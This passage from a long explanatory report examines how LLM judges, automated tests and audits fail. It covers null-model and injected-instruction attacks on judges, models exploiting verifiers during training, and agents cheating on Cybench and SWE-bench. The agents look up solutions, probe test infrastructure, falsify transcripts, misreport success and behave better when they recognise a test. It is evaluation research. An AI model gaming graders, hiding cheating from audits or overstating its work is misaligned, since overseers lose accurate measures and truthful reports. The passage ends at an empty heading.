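Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge usually writes its verdict as text. It reads a prompt containing instructions, grading criteria, the user's question and the answer or answers to grade. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, write this as

R = P(X, C)

where X is the set of answers, C is the rest of the prompt and R is the verdict. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several. A short program then extracts the number or letter from the judge's text.

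The judge receives its instructions and the answers as one text, so it can treat passages in an answer as instructions. Less deliberate features, such as length, a confident tone or tidy formatting, can also sway its verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all of them. Simple changes to format, wording and length caused errors.

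Developers normally validate a judge by its agreement with people. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, a GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human annotators on 69.2% of examples, while a single human annotator matched the majority on 65.7%. The judge's ranking of whole systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.97.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge when most answers are good, so many studies report Cohen's kappa:

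κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the tax company's accountant and an LLM judge each approve 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is only 0.5.

Even under light selection, a judge can choose less well than its overall correlation with reference labels suggests. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge whose scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 across 5,000 prompts. When the judge chose the best of four answers, it captured 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. Much of the correlation came from some prompts getting better answers than others, which does not help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test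 with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%.

### Constant answers at the top of a leaderboard

No answer in Landesberg's test was designed to exploit the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested answers designed only for that purpose. They used "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. A person would never prefer such an answer to a real one.

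Researchers submitted null models, which give the same answer to every question, to three benchmarks with a GPT-4 judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto report how often the judge prefers a system's answer to a reference model's, and MT-Bench gives scores from 1 to 10. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. An answer that imitated the format of the grading prompt did far better, apparently because the judge no longer correctly identified the answers it was comparing. The researchers then improved this answer with an automated search that used feedback from the judge but none of the benchmarks' questions.

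| Benchmark | Null model before search | Null model after search | Best verified system at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval had introduced length control because its judge favoured long answers. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, so a system can't climb the ranking just by writing more. But the null model's answer was short, so adjusting for length raised its win rate by almost ten points. Length control removes one known bias on the assumption that the rest of the verdict reflects quality.

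Keeping the grading prompt secret didn't make the judge reliable. In a test with a smaller judge, Zheng and colleagues ran their search on reworded versions of the prompt, and the resulting text still had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1% under the original prompt.

Zheng and colleagues tried to cheat deliberately, but an optimiser can find a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the optimiser adopted phrasing that the judge happened to favour. Nothing in the optimiser's history had indicated that weakness, and from the scores alone the change looked like real progress.

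A judge's ranking of systems can be fairly stable when nobody optimises for the judge. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, replacing the judge with a different model lowered most scores, but the two rankings of the systems correlated at 0.91 on one measure and 0.66 on another. A keyword rule graded some questions under both judges, which may have raised the higher figure. Repeating an evaluation with the same judge is an even weaker check of reliability. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found that judges gave very stable verdicts on repeated evaluation but often reversed them when challenged in conversation, which could shift benchmark rankings.

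### Judges that count successful attacks

Safety researchers also use LLM judges to compare red-teaming methods, which try to provoke a model into harmful output. They report each method's success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge flags an output as harmful. If the judge makes more mistakes on one method's outputs than on another's, the comparison can rank the methods in the wrong order.

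*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such verdicts against human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request repeatedly.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request.
- GCG adds a computer-optimised string to the request.
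- GCG-REINFORCE does the same, with a judge's score guiding the search.
- Best-of-n draws up to 10,000 outputs from slightly altered requests and keeps one that a judge considers harmful.

People labelled 6,642 outputs that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged. They rated each output from 1 to 5 and counted it as harmful at 3 or above, where partial compliance begins. By this standard 1,437 outputs were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of them. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.)

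The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, LlamaGuard-3, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled outputs. Half were harmful for each combination of model and method, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On outputs from direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have made JailJudge reliable, since its AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG.

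The sample leaves out the plain refusals that StrongREJECT did not flag, so these figures don't describe how judges perform on everything a model writes. The other judges would probably have got most of those refusals right too. Some apparent errors may reflect a different definition of harm, because the labellers rated the model's willingness to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Still, reported success rates count only flagged outputs, so mistakes about those outputs matter most.

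#### How many samples turn into false alarms

A red-teaming test usually counts a request as a successful attack if the judge flags any of its outputs, so a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of samples grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in every 100 harmless outputs, a model that never writes anything harmful still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent outputs. With 1,000 outputs per request, the same model appears to fail on almost every request.

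The researchers correct for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. An invented example compares a method that draws one output per request with one that draws 200. The judge again flags 1% of harmless outputs, and it catches every harmful one.

| | One output per request | 200 outputs per request |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any given output is harmful | 20% | 0.1% |
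| Requests with a flagged output (reported success) | 21% | 89% |
| Precision | 96% | 9% |
| Reported success × precision | 20% | 8% |
| Requests with at least one harmful output | 20% | 18% |

The 200-output method looks more than four times as successful before the correction and less than half as successful after it. The researchers found a similar reversal in one test, where best-of-n had the highest reported success rate of the methods compared but the lowest corrected rate.

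The correction also misses some harmful outputs, as the last row shows. The 8% is the chance that the first flagged output is harmful, but checking every flagged output would turn up a harmful one for 18% of requests. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

A more serious gap is that people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful ones it missed. Multiplying by precision corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases. If the judge missed more harmful outputs from one method than from another, the corrected ranking could be wrong too.

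#### When the judges agree

Using several judges seems an obvious safeguard. The researchers measured the agreement on each output with

agreement = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that call the output harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and a tie scores 0.

For several types of request, the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. If four judges were each right 55% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only 4% of outputs. These judges' errors clearly weren't independent, because when three of them were wrong about an output, the fourth was usually wrong too, with an accuracy as low as 17%. Their average score had no clear relationship with the human ratings either.

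Disagreement is informative in a more limited way, because it identifies results that depend on the choice of judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) re-graded the outputs of Garak, a tool that tests models for security weaknesses. Garak's default checks, which mostly follow fixed rules, disagreed with an LLM judge on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Reported success rates for the same attacks and model outputs could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction.

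### Does one judge resist manipulation better than another?

A developer choosing a judge needs to know whether the ranking of judges will change. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a test suite with 15 attacks and 8 defences. In one experiment, each judge compared a good translation with a deliberately poor one that contained an attack. The table shows how often each judge failed to choose the good translation when the attack was one type of embedded instruction, for three widely used grading prompts.

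| Judge | Vanilla prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 39% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 0% | 73% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 96% | 49% |

A different judge does best under each prompt, and Llama goes from best to worst when the prompt changes from Arena-Hard to Google Vertex. Averaging over three attacks makes the results less erratic, but Llama's failure rate still ranges from 1% to 43% depending on the prompt. Al Masoud and colleagues put the effect of the prompt at up to 40 percentage points, based on an earlier version of the same study. A judge's robustness figure therefore means little unless the prompt is also reported.

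The ranking of judges also depends on how one measures robustness. In a test of ten judges that scored single answers, JudgeLM-13B's scores were inflated least often, in 62% of attempts. GPT-4o's scores rose in 71% of attempts, but by the smallest average amount. A developer who ranks systems by score might care about any rise, while one who only rejects answers below a pass mark might care more about large rises.

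Most of these attacks insert the same fixed text for every judge, so the experiment is closer to a stress test than to an adaptive evaluation. It also doesn't compare the judges' robustness with their ordinary accuracy, and the evidence on that relationship is mixed. In one study covered by Al Masoud and colleagues' survey, attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time against open models but only 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which suggests that stronger judges are harder to attack successfully.

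In the null-model tests, by contrast, the judge that agreed most often with people also gave the null answer its highest win rate before any search. GPT-4 agreed with people on 69.2% of AlpacaEval examples, Llama-3-70B on 68.8% and Llama-3-8B on 56.0%. Without any search, the best null answer had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% under GPT-4, 0.4% under Llama-3-70B and 2.9% under Llama-3-8B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be easier to mislead because it is better at following instructions, but they had also designed the text to exploit GPT-4. After a search against each judge, the win rate was about 95% for both Llama judges and 86.5% for GPT-4. The search ran for 8,192 steps against each Llama judge and 384 against GPT-4, so the comparison is too uneven to rank the judges.

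In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven judges still chose the better answer after the two answers swapped places. The judges' rankings were similar across benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, even though their scores fell sharply on a benchmark with deliberately injected biases. However, those biases were fixed in advance, and no model learned to exploit a particular judge.

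### Judges before and after training

Mathematics provides the cleanest test because a trusted check exists. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which are judges that compare a model's final answer with a known correct one. Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones because of differences in notation. The researchers therefore had an LLM verifier recheck the rejected answers.

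The team took a small reasoning model from DeepSeek as a verifier and fine-tuned a second version to verify answers. Fine-tuning raised average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall, the share of right answers the verifier accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62. The team then used each verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model.

| Verifier used in training | Trained model's average on six mathematics tests |
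|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and original verifier | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned verifier ranked higher in the static comparison, but training against it produced the weaker model, because the model learned to write patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted. This is a modest ranking inversion in output quality. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out most of the damage from later training.

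In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) repeated the comparison with more control. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against each verifier from the same three starting points. Although the fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, and exploited the original verifier in only one.

Their explanation is that a flaw needs two things to take hold. The model has to produce the relevant pattern, and the judge has to accept it. They call the product exposure:

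exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

The fine-tuned verifier accepted one pattern with no mathematical content on 63% of problems, while the original verifier accepted it on 13%. If 2% of the 256 answers in each step contained this pattern, its exposure would be 256 × 0.02 × 0.63 = 3.2 undeserved rewards per step with the fine-tuned verifier and 0.7 with the original. In the main experiment, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

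Across 12 runs in which the model exploited its judge, the pattern it exploited first always had the highest exposure, but in only six did the judge also accept that pattern at the highest rate. Static accuracy predicted exploitation with an AUROC of 0.379, worse than chance, though this figure is based on only four judges.

A verifier can also be both accurate and robust. Another verifier, xVerify-0.5B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. In Huang's static test, it matched the fine-tuned verifier's recall and had higher precision. In Lyu's tests, it accepted each empty pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model never exploited it.

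Lyu and colleagues' model almost never produced the patterns that exploit the judge by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they first trained it to do so occasionally. Without that preparation, it did not exploit the judge at all in 300 training steps. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where few other answers earn a reward and an undeserved one therefore stands out more. They recorded whether the model exploited the judge, but not how good its mathematics was at the end of training.

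#### When the trusted judge fails too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks without a correct answer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a gold judge, much as Gao and colleagues had used a gold reward model. They trained smaller judges to imitate the gold judge's scores, then trained language models against each smaller judge. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Some of those that reasoned had learned by copying the gold judge's reasoning.

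The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed sample (Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance, multiplied by 100).

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's score for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
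| 8B, reasoning without copying | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning without copying | 85.1 | Low by the end |

The 4B judge with copied reasoning ranked fifth of six in the static test, yet models trained against it scored far higher than those trained against the top-ranked judge. If the gold judge's scores are right, this inversion is much larger than the one in mathematics.

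The gold judge's high scores were wrong, at least for the model that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4B judge. They read more than 100 of its outputs and found that it consistently refused the user's request, cited an invented policy forbidding the request, and praised its own refusal. Several attempts to fix the gold judge's scoring by adding a warning about this trick to its instructions failed. RobustJudge had already found that attacks inflated the scores gpt-oss-120b gave in 92% of attempts.

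The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another model trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% there with a similar strategy.

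A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning probably copies its blind spots too, so outputs that fool one tend to fool the other. The judges without copied reasoning had different weaknesses, which the gold judge could detect. Liu and colleagues did not have people grade the trained models, so the experiment can't show which kind of judge produced the more useful model. When models were trained with judges that didn't reason, the gold judge's scores rose before they fell, and the fall came later with larger judges. Stopping one of those runs early might have produced the more useful model.

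## Do automatic tests still measure skill when an agent can find another way to pass?

Automatic tests can still rank models in roughly the right order when some passes come from cheating. But the scores are much less reliable, and a few models can rank far from where their skill would put them. Removing the passes gained by cheating corrects some of these errors but introduces others.

An automatic test checks output with a program instead of a judge, so flattery and neat formatting do not affect the result, but the test is still a proxy. Suppose the tax company asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to write a program that calculates income tax. A unit test runs that program on 20 incomes and compares the results with official figures. A program that just stores those 20 figures will pass. So will one that handles salaries correctly but gets pensions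 wrong, if none of the 20 incomes is a pension. A correct program will fail if the test expects a rounding rule that nobody mentioned.

The agent may also be able to influence the test itself. An LLM judge normally sees only the text a model submits, so its score is a function M(y) of the output y. A test result also depends on the state of the machine, so it is M(y, e), where e includes the test's code, the stored answers and anything else the agent can reach. An agent that can influence e may pass however bad y is.

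Researchers call it cheating when an agent passes a test, or tries to, without doing the task. They use the word regardless of the agent's intent, and in some experiments nobody had told the agent that such shortcuts were not allowed.

### Passing and solving

Two rates separate the outcome from the way the agent reached it:

pass rate = tasks passed / tasks attempted

solve rate = tasks passed without cheating / tasks attempted

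Here are two invented models that each attempt 20 tasks.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 16 | 12 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 8 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 60% |
| Solve rate | 40% | 55% |

X has the higher pass rate, but Y has the higher solve rate, which excludes passes obtained by cheating. The solve rate treats every cheated task as one the model couldn't do, though an agent may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. If both models would honestly have solved a share q of the tasks they cheated on, X's honest total would be 8 + 8q and Y's would be 11 + q, making X the more skilled model whenever q is above 3/7, or about 43%. So the solve rate can also rank the models wrongly, and which rate is the better guide depends on q, which neither rate measures.

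### Dreadnode's audit of hacking puzzles

The security company Dreadnode ran the largest such test discussed here. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The checker tests only whether the flag is correct. The puzzles come from past competitions, so solutions are online, and the agents had a web search tool.

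Each model attempted every puzzle three times. The first time, its instructions didn't mention cheating. The second time, a standard instruction told it to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look up the answer. The third time, a severe instruction listed the forbidden actions, warned that they would mean automatic failure, and stated that the evaluation was monitored. An LLM judge read each of the 1,518 resulting transcripts, and a pattern-matching program searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed. The judge then reconsidered the disagreements, and a person settled those that remained.

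| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which models tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Mean pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Mean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two of them cleanly, so its score was five times too high by this standard. (The standard column leaves out Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without doing anything.)

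Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less, 0.3% of logs in one case and 3.4% of successful runs in another. The difference is partly due to definitions, because Kouremetis and colleagues count failed attempts and any search for a specific puzzle's solution, whether or not the agent found one. A pass that comes from a published solution is little evidence of hacking skill, even if it is hardly dishonest for an agent to use a search tool nobody has restricted.

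In a shorter account with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the instructions backfired and made four models cheat more. The full paper treats such increases as noise, which seems right. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one cheated pass to two. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest rise, trying to cheat on 7 tasks without an instruction and 16 with the standard one. That rise is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

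The kind of cheating changed under the severe instruction. Agents searched for solutions on 25 tasks, down from 161, but probed the test's own infrastructure on 20, up from 15. Seven models probed it for the first time. An evaluator who monitored only web searches would have thought the problem was nearly gone.

### Whether the ranking of models changed

The table shows nine of the 22 models, with counts out of 23 tasks.

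| Model | Passes, no instruction | Clean solves, no instruction | Clean solves, standard instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

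Removing the cheated passes drops Opus 4.8 from joint second to eighth and GPT-5.4 from joint ninth to joint fifteenth. But most of the order stays the same. Of the 199 pairs of models that aren't tied before or after the removal, only 13 switch order, and 12 of those involve Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 5.

Even these 13 pairs are doubtful. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination once, so they estimated the noise from tasks where a model hadn't cheated under either of two instructions. The result still changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time, so two runs of the same model can easily differ by about four tasks. None of the 13 pairs has both gaps above four tasks. Scores therefore fell sharply when cheating was excluded, but the audit found no firm change in the models' order. It did separate some models that had looked equal. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both passed 19 puzzles, but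 one solved 8 without cheating and the other 15.

The last column suggests that the solve rate can understate a model's skill. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles cleanly, more than any other model. Without an instruction, it had passed 19 but solved only 8 cleanly, so its passes were a much better guide to what it could do. Across the models, passes without an instruction correlate at 0.86 with clean solves under the standard instruction, compared with 0.72 for clean solves without an instruction. For the severe instruction, the correlations are 0.93 and 0.86. Kouremetis and colleagues, who want evaluators to report solve rates as standard practice, don't make this comparison. Some 20 models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the raw pass rate seems to have been the better measure of what these models could do without cheating.

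The likely reason is that models often cheated on puzzles they could have solved honestly. Clean solves rose from 132 with no instruction to 174 with the severe instruction. If all 42 extra solves came from the 78 tasks that models had passed by cheating, then q, the share of those tasks they could have solved honestly, was about 54%. It was probably somewhat lower, since some of the extra solves may have come from tasks where cheating had failed. Because q is close to the 43% at which X and Y switch ranks, neither rate is very reliable when two models differ a lot in how often they cheat.

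An evaluator can measure skill better by telling the model not to use shortcuts, running the test again, and counting the tasks it solves without them. Without that instruction, the rate of such solves measures how much honest work the model does when nobody asks for it.

### Coding benchmarks

SWE-bench is probably the best-known test of coding agents. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and uses the project's own tests to grade the model's patch. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset, in August 2024 and retired it on 23 February 2026. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, lists the reasons OpenAI gave. Some tests rejected correct patches over an unstated detail, such as the name of a helper function. Others checked for behaviour the task didn't mention. A model might also have seen the solutions in training, because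 the tasks were public.

These flaws make one another worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't give, a model that remembers the original patch will pass, while a skilled model that has never seen it will usually fail. The test then favours memory over skill, though no agent has tampered with anything.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Top scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A broken task can either reject correct patches or be too easy to pass. If all the broken tasks rejected correct patches, a model could score no more than about 70% without memorising answers or cheating, and 80.3% would be a sign that it had done one or the other. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't tell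 how much of the rise reflects better coding.

There is also direct evidence of shortcuts. Kouremetis and colleagues cite *DeepSWE*, an audit that found Claude Opus models exploited the project's version history in 18% to 25% of their passes on SWE-Bench Pro. They also describe an agent, built by researchers at UC Berkeley, that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without fixing anything, because it had access to the program that reported the test results. This shows that the benchmark allows such a shortcut, but not how often ordinary models take one.

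*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong and colleagues, measures cheating without requiring anyone to interpret an agent's behaviour. Its tasks have tests that contradict the written specification, so no honest solution can pass. If the specification requires a list in ascending order and the test checks for descending order, an agent that passes has followed the test against its instructions. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and a perfect score is 0%. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, stricter instructions cut this rate from over 85% to as low as 1%.

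Instructions haven't always worked so well. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with one that asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. METR, an independent evaluator, found in 2025 that frontier models hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on its general tasks but in more than 30% on research engineering tasks. The models also showed awareness that this wasn't what users wanted. Because rates can differ this much between sets of tasks, a model's cheating rate means little unless the tasks are specified.

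### Counting the cheating

The reliability of a solve rate depends on how well an audit catches cheating. Suppose an audit catches a share R of cheated passes and never flags an honest one. Model X then has 8 + 8(1 − R) apparent solves, and Y has 11 + (1 − R). Y ranks ahead only if the audit catches more than 4/7 of the cheated passes, or about 57%. A weaker audit leaves X ahead and makes the wrong ranking look verified.

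Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

Reading transcripts works better than adding tests, at least when the transcripts are short. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheated on programming problems and checked them against human review. An LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, while adding tests that the agent had never seen improved detection only minimally.

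Cheating is much harder to detect in long transcripts. Dreadnode's LLM judge overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added the pattern-matching program. Meta's HackBench, released in October 2026, tests detectors on transcripts of agents doing AI research. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes 169 transcripts. In 41 of them the agents cheated unprompted, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the cheating. A typical transcript is over a million characters long. The average one has 264 commands, and usually only one of them is the cheat that the detector has to identify.

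HackBench scores detectors by F1, which combines a detector's precision with its recall, here the share of cheating commands that it flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.47, and all the others scored below 53. Two detectors that a developer would use very differently could both score about as well as Opus 5: one with 65% precision and 65% recall, and one that found 92% of the cheating but was wrong in half of the cases it flagged.

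An auditor who wants a solve rate only needs to know whether a run involved cheating, which is easier than finding the exact command. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of dishonest runs escape notice. All 169 transcripts contain cheating, so the score doesn't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an entirely honest run. Inserted cheats may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

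Both kinds of test rely on the transcript being genuine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that a benchmark's scorer would inspect those transcripts. An audit is another metric that an agent can adapt to, and if the audit's verdicts are used in training, a model could learn to cheat in ways that the audit misses.

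### Why training produces this behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the usual suspected cause of this shortcut-taking. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a model may settle on an unintended solution if a training task rewards it, so developers have to design these tasks carefully. That explains tricks specific to a task, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would look for shortcuts in a test it has never seen.

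Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for a more general tendency to do what the grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions favoured the grader more. Because the versions came from the same run, differences in design or training data between models can't explain the trend, but a single run can't show how far the result generalises.

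*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 training attempts. If these are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, the skills specific to each kind get 1,000 attempts of practice, compared with only 100 if they are spread over 100 kinds. A habit of working out what the checker rewards gets practice in all 10,000 attempts either way. Developers add variety to make models more generally capable, so if the prediction holds, adding variety would also strengthen a habit they don't want.

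More capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between solve rate and cheating across their 22 models. The AI Security Institute also found no clear trend, and attributed much of the difference between models to the specifics of each one's alignment training.

### The newest models

The best evidence that developers can reduce cheating comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The broad definition of cheating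 covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
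| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Differences this large between models on the same tasks are unlikely to be due to chance, and they show that current training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating.

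It is harder to tell from these results whether the newest models are better than their predecessors. Dreadnode's audit used older models and very different tasks, so the drop from 65% for Opus 4.8 to 4% for Opus 5.5 does not establish a trend. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports higher rates for the same new models on a third benchmark, which is still in progress. The rates were about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, though Gray Swan's test had rated the two equal. Some of Fable's cheating was easy to miss because the numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the grader's correct verdicts at first looked like mistakes.

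The same post suggests that models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative, because they come from one environment and one added line, which the author picked as the most "telling" of the changes tried in an earlier post. If the effect is general, though, a low cheating rate in a recognisable test is weaker evidence about ordinary use. Dreadnode's result would also be harder to interpret, because the severe instruction both forbade the shortcuts and told models that someone was monitoring the evaluation.

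Recognising a test can also raise a score directly. Anthropic investigated Claude Opus 4.6's performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions, and found cases where the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decoded its answer key. Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from getting the answers this way, but the model can still notice that a situation looks artificial.

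Records of real work avoid that problem because nobody staged the tasks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't get to work. That rate is far below those on most benchmarks built to tempt an agent. But the users in those sessions had no second score to compare with the agent's report, and a developer whose agents run thousands of sessions a day would receive dozens of false reports of success.

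## Do leaderboards and human raters hold up better?

Leaderboards and human raters hold up well against some kinds of adaptation, but badly against models that learn what voters and raters approve of. Human votes are also a proxy for quality, and developers have strong reasons to win them, yet several of the experiments above treated them as the truth. Frick and colleagues, for instance, judged reward models by how well the models trained with them did on Chatbot Arena.

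### From votes to a rating

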